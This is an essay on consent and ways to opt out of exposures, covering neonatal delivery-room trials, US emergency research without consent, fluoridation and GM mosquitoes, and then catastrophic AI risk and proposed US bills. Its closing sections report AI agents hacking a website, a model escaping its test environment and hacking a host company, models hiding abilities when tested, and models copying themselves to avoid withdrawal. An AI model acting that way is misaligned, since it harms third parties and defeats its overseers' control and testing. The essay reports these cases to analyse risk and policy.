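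Asking parents for consent before birth is impractical when few babies will need the treatment. MINVI, a trial at ten centres, compared squeezing blood along the umbilical cord towards the baby with clamping and cutting the cord immediately, in babies born at or near full term who were limp or slow to breathe. About 3% of term babies are in this condition, according to *Parental Perspectives on a Trial Using Waived Informed Consent at Birth* (Katheria, Schmolzer and colleagues, 2023). Staff would have had to approach about 33 families before birth for each baby in the trial, or roughly 40,000 families for the 1,201 babies Katheria and colleagues count in it. Nearly all of those families would have worried about an emergency that didn't happen.

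Parents disagree about whether that would be worthwhile. *Parental perceptions of informed consent in a study of tracheal intubations* (Tippmann, Schäfer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of parents in a German trial of two instruments for placing a breathing tube. Asked whether all families should hear about such a trial before birth, even though only one newborn in 60 needs a tube, 31 parents said yes and 28 said no. Asked about the best time to discuss emergency trials, 20 of 60 parents chose before birth and 40 chose some time after it. Only one of the 60 had been asked before birth, so most were imagining what that would be like.

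Asking before birth also misses women who arrive in advanced labour or have had little prenatal care. Katheria and colleagues argue that this limits enrolment of the sickest babies, who might benefit most from the research. At some SafeBoosC-III centres, babies born in an emergency missed the trial because nobody had time to ask the parents.

Trials can give parents some control without a full consent process before every birth. At MINVI's lead centre, staff posted information about the trial in obstetricians' offices and delivery rooms so that parents could opt out. Posters are easy to miss, as the neoGASTRIC parents showed, but a few sentences from a midwife at a routine appointment would reach more people. Trials can also seek consent in two steps, as FEAST did, with a brief spoken request first and full consent later. Tippmann and colleagues cite research in which many parents of babies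 in a trial for brain injury caused by lack of oxygen preferred this to deferral. The two-step approach cannot work if treatment must start within seconds of an unexpected emergency.

### Why parents' answers differ

Surveys of parents seem to support opposite conclusions about deferral. In the MINVI trial, hospitals used one method of treating the umbilical cord for a year and then switched to the other. They enrolled babies under a waiver of consent and asked parents afterwards for consent to collect further data, so for families it worked much like deferred consent. Katheria and colleagues later emailed 1,074 families, and 121 replied. Of those, 111 (92%) found it acceptable that staff had approached them after delivery, and 116 (96%) would be comfortable with another child joining a similar study.

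In the German trial, staff sought consent before enrolment from some parents and afterwards from others. Satisfaction with the form of consent was almost the same in both groups, at 24 of the 29 parents asked beforehand and 26 of the 31 asked afterwards.

American parents interviewed for research published in April 2026 were less favourable to deferred consent. The 38 parents came from six places, and their babies had recently been in intensive care. Interviewers described imaginary trials, some with prior consent and some that sought consent only after randomisation. Parents rated the trials with deferred consent as less acceptable overall. They thought these trials gave families less control and less chance to decide in line with their values, and showed less respect for babies and families. Whether doctors really were uncertain about the treatments strongly affected what parents would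 accept.

| | MINVI survey (Katheria and colleagues) | German trial (Tippmann and colleagues) | US interviews (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents who answered | 121 | 60 | 38 |
| Had their own baby been in the trial? | Yes | Yes | No, the trials were imaginary |
| Procedures each parent judged | The one they had experienced | The one they had experienced | Prior consent and consent after randomisation |
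| Main result | 92% found being approached after delivery acceptable | 83% satisfied when asked before enrolment, 84% when asked after | Lower ratings for consent after randomisation |
| Who was missing | Refusers, bereaved parents and nearly 90% of those contacted | Parents of 13 babies who declined | Not stated |

Sampling is the most obvious weakness of the MINVI survey. Only about 11% of the families replied, and the researchers did not contact the seven who had refused or the four whose babies had died. Those 11 families could hardly have changed the overall result, but the 953 who did not reply could have. The German sample is much more complete for families who took part, but it also leaves out those who refused.

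Having been in a real trial also matters. The MINVI parents had watched their own babies get through an emergency, and the email inviting them to the survey included the trial's results. Sixty per cent thought taking part had been good for their child's health, though some of this may be gratitude for the care itself. Katheria and colleagues mention an Irish survey in which 76% of parents opposed a waiver, and a Canadian one in which 93% did not favour consent after the intervention. None of those parents had been in a trial run under a waiver. Parents whose babies have already been treated have reasons to accept what happened, so the contrast doesn't establish that people fear such procedures only until they experience them.

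Much of the remaining difference is probably because the US parents compared deferral with prior consent, while the MINVI parents did not have to choose between the two. Deferral unsurprisingly scored lower on control, since nobody asks parents first. Parents can accept a procedure and still prefer another, just as the Dutch patients in ULTRA overwhelmingly agreed with deferral although only about a third preferred it. The US parents' lower rating doesn't mean that they would have rejected deferral in every trial.

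The wording of the MINVI question may also have raised the figure. Parents could agree that it was acceptable "to be approached after delivery" while minding that the hospital had already applied the trial's procedure. The question about another child is better evidence, because it covered the whole design.

In an earlier survey, *Waiver of Consent in a Trial Intervention Occurring at Birth*, Rich and Katheria (2017) asked 49 parents about another trial that had enrolled babies under a waiver, and 69% had positive or strongly positive feelings. Katheria and colleagues later cited this survey as finding that 69% preferred the waiver. But parents can like a study their baby was in without preferring the way researchers enrolled the baby.

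The German trial comes closest to a fair comparison, because real parents in the same trial were asked for consent at different times. Six parents asked after enrolment (19%) felt some pressure to agree, compared with two asked beforehand (7%). With so few people, the difference could easily be due to chance, but it is worth testing in a larger trial. Parents may find it awkward to object once staff have done the procedure and their baby depends on those same staff.

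### Deferral as the default in the delivery room

In October 2025, *The Lancet Child & Adolescent Health* published a debate titled *Should deferred consent be the default for delivery room trials?* At present, researchers who want to defer consent must show why they cannot ask first. Making deferral the default would reverse this burden, so that someone would have to show why researchers should ask first.

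Supporters of deferral worry most about which babies are missing from trials. Katheria, Schmölzer and colleagues (2023), in *A Narrative Review of the Rationale for Conducting Neonatal Emergency Studies*, argue that many emergency studies select healthier patients because researchers can inform their families ahead of time. Doctors may then learn little about sicker babies, who still receive treatments that nobody has tested properly. The MINVI survey adds that babies outside trials face comparable risks because doctors' habits differ.

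There is some evidence that dropping prior consent helps enrolment. *Partial waiver of consent to overcome translational science barriers* describes a study of whether pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen through the skin, are less accurate on darker skin. Staff had spent a lot of time seeking consent from new mothers, often too late to take the measurements. A partial waiver raised enrolment without creating a gap between Black and white babies. But the study was non-invasive and carried minimal risk, so it offers little evidence of how parents would react to a trial of resuscitation.

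Some parent representatives also support deferred consent. Parents who helped design the Australian-led oxygen monitoring trial argued for it. A family advisory group backed it for a trial of two ways of controlling breathing support, according to *Study protocol for the volume targeted mask ventilation versus pressure ventilation*. Their support counts for more than investigators' assurances, although parents who advise researchers may be keener on research than most other parents.

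By contrast, *The ethical issues regarding consent to clinical trials*, a 2015 systematic review, found almost universal agreement among parents and clinicians that parents should give or decline consent. It concluded that the research "strongly rebuts" the idea of dropping the requirement for parental consent in trials with newborns. But it also found existing consent procedures unsatisfactory, along with every alternative that researchers had studied.

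Opponents can also question how much deferral improves representation. In an earlier trial mentioned in Katheria and colleagues' survey, centres with a waiver enrolled between 25% and 90% of eligible babies, so something other than consent was evidently keeping many babies out. *Updated recommendations for the design of therapeutic trials for neonatal seizures* also points out that many trials of urgent treatments for newborns have obtained full written consent, sometimes by phone, fax or secure email.

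Vestager and colleagues favour a third option, opt-out, which they think is better in principle than deferral for comparing common practices because parents get a say before anything happens. Their trial suggests that opt-out would be difficult to introduce. Committees refused it at as many centres as used it, and one consultant struggled to use it because the procedure was unclear. Opt-out also needs a parent who can listen, so it cannot replace deferral when nobody can talk to the parents in time.

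Deferred consent seems too broad a default for all delivery-room trials, because some leave more time to ask parents than others. In MINVI, staff had seconds to act and could not predict which babies would need help, so deferral is reasonable if parents have had some notice during pregnancy. The breathing support trial enrols babies born between 23 and 28 weeks. Some of their mothers will have arrived minutes before the birth, but others will have been in hospital for days, already discussing the baby's chances with doctors. The Swiss plan for SafeBoosC-III handled this difference more sensibly than a general default would. Staff could enrol a baby without asking only if they had been unable to contact the parents and saw no obvious sign against including the baby.

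## What makes a way out of an exposure real

A refusal is useful only if it reaches the people who can act on it and changes what they do. If a pregnant woman reads a poster about a delivery-room trial and decides against it, but nobody tells the staff before her baby is born, the baby may enter the trial anyway.

An exit is a way for a person to avoid or end an exposure. Keeping data about the exposure out of a study is different, although trials often call both "opting out".

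### What a refusal can stop

| Kind of refusal | What it changes for the person | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Before exposure | Prevents the exposure | A Nudge Study patient returns the form in time and gets no text messages |
| During exposure | Ends whatever remains of it | A stroke patient declines, and staff take off the nitroglycerin patch |
| Withdrawal of data | Changes the study's records but not the exposure | A dialysis patient in the TiME trial phones to keep her data out, and her session length stays the same |
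| Objection without effect | Nothing | A patient in SUNSET-ICU dislikes the night staffing, which is the same for the whole unit |

A person can get out of an exposure by refusing it before or while it happens, but not merely by withdrawing data or objecting. Withdrawing data can protect her privacy, but if the treatment continues, she still bears its risk, and the researchers may never learn that it harmed her. An objection that doesn't protect the person who makes it may still help change a policy if enough other people object too.

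### Four conditions for an exit

Someone who does not want to be exposed to something, and who officially has a way out, could still end up exposed for four reasons. She may not know about the exposure or the way out. She may find out too late. She may refuse in time and still be exposed. Or refusing may work, but require a greater sacrifice than she can bear.

A real exit therefore has to meet four conditions: the person knows about it, she can use it in time, it ends the exposure, and the burden of using it is bearable. Meeting one condition does not make up for failing another, since an effective exit that imposes no burden is still useless to someone who has never heard of it. These conditions overlap with Simmons's conditions for tacit consent, but his concern when silence counts as consent and do not require that an objection be effective.

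"Bearable" is the vaguest of the four. Posting a form is bearable for almost anyone, and losing a home is not. Between these extremes, whether a way out is bearable depends on how serious the exposure is and on how much money, time and health the person has. One household may easily afford a water filter that the household next door cannot.

### The US rule for emergency research

American emergency trials are a hard test of these conditions, because people have to refuse before they know they will need to. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research*, usually cited as 21 CFR 50.24, lets researchers enrol patients in life-threatening emergencies without consent. One requirement is that there is no reasonable way to identify in advance who is likely to become eligible. Researchers studying car crashes therefore can't write to every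 future participant, as the Nudge Study's researchers could, and have to tell a whole city about a trial that will enrol a few dozen of its residents.

The rule allows researchers to enrol patients without consent, but it gives patients several chances to stay out. Researchers must work out how long the treatment can wait and commit to trying to reach a legal representative within that time. If no representative is available, they must try to find another family member and ask whether he or she objects. Under FDA guidance, staff must not enrol a patient whose relative objects. They must also respect a refusal from a conscious patient, even if she cannot give full consent.

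Before the trial starts, researchers must publicise their plans and consult representatives of the communities involved. The consultation has to be a two-way discussion. The FDA takes "communities" to mean both people in the area and people at higher risk of the condition, such as heart patients for a cardiac arrest trial.

Consulting a community is not the same as getting its members' consent, and the guidance rejects the idea that a community can consent on their behalf. An ethics committee can approve a trial over local objections if it records its reasons. It can also exclude a group that opposes the trial, if staff can recognise the group's members, or keep the trial out of the area altogether. Consultation therefore gives residents some influence over whether a trial takes place, but no added protection if their objections are overruled.

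The rule does not require trials to let people refuse in advance. The FDA leaves this to ethics committees, though it encourages researchers to help people avoid research they would object to. Trials that do let people refuse commonly use a bracelet. CBS News reported that the bracelet for the trial of PolyHeme, an experimental blood substitute, was light-blue plastic and read "I Decline the Northfield PolyHeme Study."

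### How many people know and how many refuse

Recent trials have put a lot of work into publicity. *Community consultation and public disclosure for the Randomized Trial of Sedative Choice for Intubation* (Lewis, Israel and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of two common sedatives, ketamine and etomidate, in 2,365 critically ill adults who needed a breathing tube. Researchers at six hospitals surveyed 789 people in waiting rooms, held nine town hall meetings, and bought social media advertisements that got 1.2 million views. The trial's website explained how to get an opt-out bracelet. These efforts cost about $18,800 per hospital, excluding the coordinating centre's work.

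A view of an advertisement is weak evidence that someone learned anything. Five of the hospitals reported clicks on their advertisements, which totaled about 10,500 from 758,000 views, or 1.4%. People who didn't click may have read the advertisement or scrolled past it. The town halls drew 156 people.

Asking people who ended up in a trial is a better test. The PAMPer trial tested giving plasma, the liquid part of blood, to badly injured patients in air ambulances. People could ask for an opt-out bracelet by phone or email. *Patient and surrogate attitudes via an interviewer-administered survey* (Campwala, Guyette and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with 93 patients and relatives about enrolments at the Pittsburgh site. None had heard of the trial through the consultation or publicity, and none had known that opting out was possible. Eight (8.6%) said they would have opted out.

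For those eight, the exit failed on the first condition, however well the bracelets worked. The figure is rough because the interviews took place a median of three and a half years after enrolment, and nearly half of the respondents did not remember the enrolment. The 32 people who refused to be interviewed may also have included some who were angry about it. The answers also depended on hindsight. While 88% approved of their own or their relative's enrolment without consent, only 80% did when asked to imagine that the trial had found no benefit or had gone badly.

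The PolyHeme trial was far more controversial, and more people heard of it. Ambulance crews in several American cities gave bleeding patients either PolyHeme, a blood substitute, or salt water. Relias Media's *ED patients unsure about waiving consent* describes a survey of emergency department patients in which only about 8% knew of the trial, even after widespread news reports. In the Richmond area of Virginia, about 50 people opted out by getting a bracelet and about 40 patients entered the trial, according to VCU News' *National research study concludes on blood substitute for use in trauma cases* (2006). Anyone who might have been injured could have opted out, so in a city of roughly 200,000 people, about one in 4,000 did.

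In a pilot trial of estrogen for trauma patients with dangerously low blood pressure, nobody opted out. *Feasibility and experience of using exception from informed consent in a pilot study* treats this as part of a successful consultation. The lack of opt-outs could equally mean that hardly anyone knew about the trial.

Many more people dislike these trials than opt out of them. In *Public Approval of Exception From Informed Consent in Emergency Clinical Trials*, Feldman, Hey and colleagues (2019) combined consultation surveys from 27 trials, with 42,448 respondents. While 73% approved of being enrolled themselves, only 58% approved of the exception in principle. Even if half of those who did not approve of their own enrolment were undecided, more than one person in eight would be opposed. Approval was lower in surveys with larger shares of African American and male respondents, and both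 groups made up a smaller share of the surveys than of the trials.

Some people who would refuse also fail to opt out at each step. Suppose a trial without bracelets would enrol 1,000 people, 86 of whom would have refused, as the PAMPer survey suggests. If 8% of those 86 know about the trial, seven people could ask for a bracelet. If all seven get one and half are wearing it when they are hurt, paramedics can leave three or four of them out of the trial. The other 82 or so are enrolled in a trial they would have refused. The refusal and awareness figures come from different surveys, the share wearing bracelets is invented, and people who would object may be more likely than others to notice a trial. But even if all 86 knew about the trial and got bracelets, half of them would not be wearing one when they were hurt.

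### When a paramedic finds a bracelet

A paramedic who finds a bracelet before starting the trial treatment should leave the patient out of the trial and give ordinary care. The FDA says that staff should be trained in a trial's opt-out methods and should look for bracelets and similar evidence "as time permits". This limit is sensible, because staff should stop a patient's bleeding before searching their wrists, but it means that staff can miss a bracelet when the patient most needs them to find it.

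The University of Alabama at Birmingham (UAB) offers a silicone bracelet to people who want to stay out of a trauma trial called TAP, and tells them to wear it for as long as the trial runs, from February 2023 to December 2026. It warns that the bracelet may not be on them when they arrive at the hospital and that they "might still be enrolled". Wearing a bracelet is a small burden on any one day, but almost four years is a lot to ask of someone who wants to be left alone, and a person who objects to several trials may need several bracelets. A second UAB page gives the wording on the bracelet as "Opt Out of Trauma Research", which seems a better idea because one bracelet could cover every such trial.

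A registry would spare people from wearing anything. Mawocha (2011), in *Utilization of opt-out registries in emergency clinical research*, suggests that researchers keep a list of people who have refused and check each patient's name against it before enrolment. In a survey at an American university, of 51 people who would or might opt out, 22 wanted to do so by talking to the researchers, 20 wanted to do it online, and only two chose a bracelet. Fewer than 8% of those invited responded, so the exact numbers mean little, but the bracelet's unpopularity is believable. Staff cannot look up an unconscious patient who has no identification, so using both a registry and bracelets would identify some people whom either one alone would miss.

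If staff enrol someone despite her refusal, her data may stay in the trial. UAB has made two different promises about this for TAP. On one page, it says it will not use any information from such an enrolment. On another, it offers to remove the person from the study but says the FDA requires it to keep the information already collected. The FDA requires this because letting people withdraw their data could bias a trial. That reason is weak here, because someone who put on a bracelet months before her accident refused without knowing which treatment she would get or whether it would work. Researchers might still need to report serious harm, but they could leave her out of the main results without biasing the comparison.

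What a bracelet can prevent also depends on the trial. In the PolyHeme trial, a bracelet that paramedics saw in time kept the patient from receiving an experimental product. In the sedative trial, a bracelet would only have meant that a doctor chose the drug instead of it being assigned at random. That may be exactly what the patient wanted, but a patient who needed a breathing tube would probably still have received ketamine or etomidate, because doctors already used both.

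### Exposures that one person cannot refuse

In all these trials, staff could in principle treat one patient differently from the next. Other exposures reach everyone in a place at once.

REDUCE MRSA, the trial of ways to prevent resistant infections, gave patients only a partial way out. In some of its intensive care units, staff washed every patient daily with antiseptic and put antibiotic ointment in their noses. Patients who are awake can normally refuse a wash, as they can refuse other care. But washing everyone else changes the bacteria in the unit, and a patient who refuses is still exposed to them. Someone who needs intensive care can rarely move to a different unit.

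People can partly opt out of fluoridated water. In the 1960s Gladys Ryan, an Irish mother, sued to stop the state from adding fluoride to the public water supply. In Ryan v Attorney General, the Irish courts recognised a constitutional right to bodily integrity but held that fluoridation did not violate it, and the programme went ahead. A household that objects can still buy bottled water or a filter that removes fluoride. This greatly reduces the exposure, but the family has to pay for it and will still drink tap water at school and in restaurants.

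Residents have no practical way to avoid mosquitoes released near their homes. The company Oxitec planned to release genetically modified male mosquitoes in the Florida Keys to reduce the numbers of a species that spreads dengue and Zika. In a non-binding vote in November 2016, a majority across the county supported a trial, but about two-thirds of voters in Key Haven, the neighbourhood chosen for it, were against. The trial did not go ahead there. In 2021 Oxitec released mosquitoes on other islands in the Keys, placing boxes of eggs on the land of people who had agreed to host them. Those hosts gave something close to prior consent, but the mosquitoes also reached neighbours who had not given it.

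The opponents in Key Haven got what they wanted because most of their neighbours agreed with them. An opponent on one of the other islands could speak at meetings, sue or move away, but only moving would have ended the exposure.

### Hume's ship

People have long told objectors to move. Some political philosophers, following John Locke, held that people who stay in a country tacitly consent to its government, since they could leave. David Hume replied in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has no free choice to leave. He compared the peasant to a man carried aboard a ship while asleep. It is absurd to say that the man consents to the captain's authority by staying on board, since he can escape it only if he is willing to "leap into the ocean, and perish".

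Jumping off the ship meets three of the four conditions for an exit. The man knows about the railing, he can reach it at any time, and jumping would certainly free him from the captain. It fails only because he would die, which shows why the harm of leaving has to be a separate condition.

It also matters that he was asleep, so he never chose to board. A passenger who bought a ticket cannot get off in mid-ocean either, but has much less to complain about, because he could have stayed ashore. A difficult exit is easier to defend when people chose to enter. When nobody asked them, as with the PAMPer patients and the mosquito hosts' neighbours, leaving should be easy.

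Even if Hume's argument is right, the captain may do nothing wrong by giving orders, because someone has to steer and the sleeping man would drown with everyone else if nobody did. Hume thought people should obey governments because society could not survive otherwise, not because they had agreed to. Similarly, a shared exposure without an exit might be justified by its benefits and by a fair way of deciding on it, but the people in charge cannot claim that everyone who stayed has agreed to it.

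### Democratic approval and the right to withdraw

The philosopher of technology Ibo van de Poel has tried to work out what such a justification would require. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience of using it to assess its benefits and risks straightforwardly. Google Glass was experimental in this sense, unlike a bridge of a familiar design. Some effects of an experimental technology will appear only once people are using it, so introducing it amounts to an experiment on society.

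Van de Poel gives three reasons why asking for informed consent, which the engineering ethicists Martin and Schinzinger had proposed, is inadequate. It may be impossible to identify everyone a technology could affect. The information people would need may not exist yet. And where a risk is collective, as with a nuclear meltdown, requiring everyone's consent would let any one person block the technology, however large its benefits to everyone else.

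Martin and Schinzinger suggested that a group representing people with similar interests and exposure could consent on their behalf. Van de Poel points out that they do not say whether the group must be unanimous. If it must, the requirement may again be too strict. If a majority is enough, it is doubtful that the result is still informed consent.

His own framework has 16 conditions, which he derives from the principles of medical ethics. Four of them do the work of consent:

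- people in the experiment are informed;
- democratically legitimate bodies approve it;
- the people in it can influence how it is set up, run, changed and stopped;
- they can withdraw from it.

Other conditions require the organisers to contain risks, expand gradually, keep the ability to stop, avoid locking society into the technology, protect vulnerable people, share risks and benefits fairly, and reverse any harm or else compensate for it. Van de Poel recognises that democratic approval alone could let a majority sacrifice a few people for the common good, and he relies on the conditions about influence, withdrawal and fairness to prevent this.

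Withdrawal is straightforward when the risk is individual. In one of his examples, someone worried about nanoparticles in a sunscreen can buy a different brand. When the exposure is shared, one person can withdraw in only two ways. She can leave the area, but then the right is useful only to the extent that she is able to move. Or the organisers can stop the whole experiment at her request, but that gives her the veto that was a reason for rejecting individual consent.

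Having to move can be a heavy burden even in a small experiment. *Moving out of the Human Vivarium* (Mollen, 2023) discusses the right to withdraw from live-in laboratories, where researchers study people in their homes and constantly expose them to experimental interventions. If the experiment is built into the home, a resident may have to give up the home to leave the experiment. At least some residents will have known this when they moved in, unlike the man on Hume's ship.

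The framework works better for shared exposures if the right to withdraw belongs to a group. Key Haven withdrew in roughly this sense. But the outcome depends on who counts as the group, since in the same election a majority in Key Haven voted against the trial and a majority in the county voted for it. Wherever officials draw the line, some people inside it will be outvoted and have no way out of the exposure, though they may have had a fair say and may deserve extra protection or compensation.

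A group's decision to withdraw is also useful only if the exposure can end. A water company can stop adding fluoride, and the treated water will soon run out of the pipes. Oxitec designed its mosquitoes so that the inserted gene would die out in the wild after the releases stopped. But scientists have also designed gene drives, genetic changes meant to spread through a wild population by themselves. If residents voted against a gene drive a year after its release, there might be no way to stop it.

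## Whether anyone can leave the exposure to catastrophic AI risk

Someone who distrusts AI products can often avoid them, much as someone worried about nanoparticles can buy a different sunscreen. Avoiding AI products protects her from some harms, such as bad medical advice from a chatbot, but not from the harm AI systems do to people who never chose to use them.

An ambient risk is one that falls on people wherever they are and whatever they choose to use. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) mentions a small example. In May 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, hacked into a German website and turned it into a message board for each other. The site's owners could not have prevented this by avoiding ChatGPT.

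Other ambient risks are much larger. The July 2026 version of the *FRONTIER Act*, a U.S. House bill on advanced AI, sets the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The worst case is human extinction. Companies are trying to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities, and nobody yet knows how to ensure that it would share human goals. If it did not, it might take control of the world and kill everyone.

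### Whether anyone asked the public

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI companies to a reckless taxi driver. A drawbridge is rising, and the driver asks the family in the back seat whether he should try to jump it. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Häggström points out that this driver at least asks his passengers. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives his company may be risking.

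In *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the Future of Life Institute also accuses technology companies of proceeding without "broad public consent". Linnet Taylor argues in Issues in Science and Technology's *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation* that companies are experimenting on the whole of society, while regulation leaves individuals responsible for their own safety. Whether releasing an AI system legally counts as research affects which rules apply to it, but people who cannot escape the risk are exposed either way.

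There is much less agreement about the size of the risk. Häggström puts it well into double digits. He cites a 2023 interview in which Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, put it at 10% to 25%. Amodei has since criticised the theoretical arguments for expecting disaster, saying that people who don't build AI systems every day misjudge how often neat stories about AI turn out to be wrong. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström replies that if Amodei's experience gives him grounds for optimism, he should explain them. Some sceptics' objection that an AI without a robot body can only produce text is weaker now that agents can break into other people's computers. An AI could also persuade or pay people to act for it.

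Philosophers also disagree about whether consent is the right test. Sven Ove Hansson thinks the concept does not fit decisions that affect whole groups at once. Nick Bostrom compares what people stand to gain and lose from superintelligence without asking whether they have agreed to it.

### Five possible ways out

None of the obvious ways to escape a risk of extinction meets all four conditions for a real exit: awareness, timing, effectiveness and a bearable burden.

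| Possible way out | Can a person use it in time? | Does it end the exposure? | Is it bearable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not using AI | Usually, although other software increasingly includes it | No | Often |
| Keeping personal data out of training | Only before the company trains on the data | No | Usually |
| Moving away | If there is enough warning | Not if the danger is global | Not for most people |
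| Entering a refuge | Only before the disaster reaches it | Perhaps for a pandemic, but probably not for a hostile superintelligence | Only for a few |
| Compensation or insurance | Only afterwards | No | Usually |

Refusing to use AI is the easiest way to try to opt out, but a person who refuses gives up the benefits and still faces the catastrophic risk. A large boycott might reduce the money available for building more powerful systems, but that protection would depend on many other people refusing too.

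Keeping someone's data out of AI training, like the opt-out phone call in the TiME dialysis trial, affects only how that data is used. It can protect her privacy or her rights over her writing, but a model trained without her emails would be just as dangerous.

Moving away would help only if the danger stayed in one place. Opponents of the mosquito trial in the Florida Keys could leave the Keys, but nobody knows where an AI catastrophe would start, and a superintelligence trying to take over the world would not stay within one country's borders.

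Refuges are more promising for some disasters than others. If someone used AI to design a deadly virus, people on a remote island with enough food might survive, provided nobody brought the infection with them. A hostile superintelligence, however, could probably find the island. A refuge for 1,000 people might save humanity, but it would have room for only one person in eight million.

Compensation works best for smaller harms. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a draft bill, the SAFE AI Act, that would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. This could help the owners of a hacked website, and it would give companies a reason to be careful. But a company can't pay more than its assets and insurance cover, and after an extinction nobody would be left to pay or be paid. Companies could instead pay people in advance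 for bearing the risk, but if nobody can turn down the deal, the payment doesn't make it voluntary.

Anyone planning to flee would also need to know when the danger began. Irwin cites a Reuters report that OpenAI officials had known about the German incident for weeks and kept it quiet. A model's public release may come too late as a warning, because companies must first run the model themselves to test it. The Office of Rep. Lieu, a member of Congress, describes how an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment in 2026 and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

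### Asking only the survivors

If nobody can refuse beforehand, perhaps developers could ask for approval later. People might be very glad that someone had built superintelligence if it had cured most diseases.

Suppose that building an advanced AI system has a 10% chance of killing everyone. If people survive, a polling company asks whether they approve of the decision to build it, and 99% say yes. Nobody would be alive to poll otherwise, so every poll ever conducted would show 99% approval. The same would be true if the chance of killing everyone had been 50% or 95%, so the result can't be used to judge whether the gamble was acceptable.

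Emergency trials have a milder version of this problem. Surveys of deferred consent leave out most patients who died, but hospital records still show how many died, and researchers can ask some of their relatives. After an extinction, there would be no relatives to ask and nobody to read the records.

Survivors would also judge by the outcome. Häggström describes how physicists preparing the first nuclear test in 1945 worried that it might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They concluded that this was very unlikely, but wrote in their report that further work was "highly desirable". The test went ahead, and scientists now know that it could not have ignited the atmosphere. The physicists did not know that at the time, and our relief at the outcome does not show that they were entitled to take the chance.

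In medicine, asking for consent afterwards at least lets patients decide whether to stay in the trial. After a smaller AI disaster, the injured and bereaved could likewise demand that companies stop, but after human extinction no one would be left to do so.

### Releasing AI in stages

Developers could keep some of the value of deferred consent by releasing AI gradually. They might begin with a few users and limited abilities, look for problems, and let the public object before each new stage. This helps only if the early stages cannot cause a catastrophe, problems show up before the next stage, and someone can stop that stage.

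There is some evidence that governments can withdraw a model after its release. According to the Office of Rep. Lieu, the US Department of Commerce used an export law in 2026 to shut down two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because of their advanced hacking abilities. But this approach only works if a company controls the computers that run the model. People who have downloaded a model can keep using their copies, and a model that had secretly copied itself to other computers would also be hard to withdraw.

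Small problems are also an unreliable guide to large ones. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) models safety tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its chance of causing a catastrophe. A system with a 10% chance of killing everyone would pass such a test 90% of the time, and one with a 20% chance would pass 80% of the time. Bostrom notes that such tests can identify terrible systems but can't reliably tell these two apart. Häggström points out that real tests could be worse, because a capable model might recognise that it was being tested and hide what it could do.

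Even if each stage seems acceptable, the risks accumulate. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a risk of up to 2% that continued AI development ends in extinction. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. To keep the total risk at 2%, each of the 35 could carry a risk of only about one in 1,700.

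Staged releases are still much better than one irreversible launch, because people can learn from the failures they survive and later stages can still be refused. But no individual can opt out of the next stage, because it would affect her even if she objected.

### Why nobody can have a veto

In medicine, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, a single patient who is not an expert can veto an intervention "even against the will of many expert physicians". This is usually workable because her veto stops only her own treatment.

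If everyone had a veto over superintelligence, a single refusal would decide the matter for everyone. Suppose that a project needs the agreement of 1,000 people, and that each independently has a 1% chance of refusing. The chance that all of them accept is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. With eight billion people, the chance of unanimity would be about 0.03% even if each person had only a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing. People influence each other, so their decisions are not independent, but it is hard to imagine any large project that nobody on Earth would oppose.

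Hansson argues that this leaves no good way to apply informed consent to such projects. If everyone has a veto, hardly any project that affects many people can go ahead. If they do not, Hansson thinks it is wrong to call the procedure informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". Häggström accepts the dilemma and notes that a universal veto would have prevented much of the technological progress that has made people richer.

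A rule of unanimity also favours whatever happens by default. One objector could stop companies from building superintelligence if they needed everyone's permission, but one enthusiast could keep the work going if governments needed everyone's permission to stop it. Most of people's disagreement is about which of these should need permission, and they would have to settle that before choosing such a rule.

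Hansson also objects that asking for consent invites people to accept or reject a finished proposal when they should have a part in shaping it. This seems right for AI. Someone might oppose a superintelligence built in a hurry by competing companies but support one built slowly under international supervision. She can't express that preference if a company asks only whether she accepts its latest model.

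### Refusing together

The remaining option is for people to refuse as a group. Häggström thinks companies should not proceed without "democratically legitimate collective consent", and he later suggested that a solid majority of the world's population would be a reasonable minimum. He thinks this would require elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it.

The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement on superintelligence similarly calls for a prohibition that governments would lift only after a broad scientific consensus that the technology can be safe and controllable, and after "strong public buy-in". By November 2025 more than 50,000 people had signed, including five Nobel laureates, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*. The second condition is important because the public might not want to live with a superintelligence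 even if scientists agreed it was safe. But the statement does not define strong buy-in or say who would measure it.

By December 2026 members of the US Congress had proposed several ways to stop a dangerous model, though none had become law.

The most sweeping proposal was a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. Employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but Cappelletti gave it little chance of passing.

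Hashim and colleagues compare three less drastic bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Who would test models | How the government could stop one |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Block models that seem unacceptably dangerous, and limit how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Refuse the approval that every advanced model would need before release |
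| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | Block dangerous models, though without binding federal safety standards |

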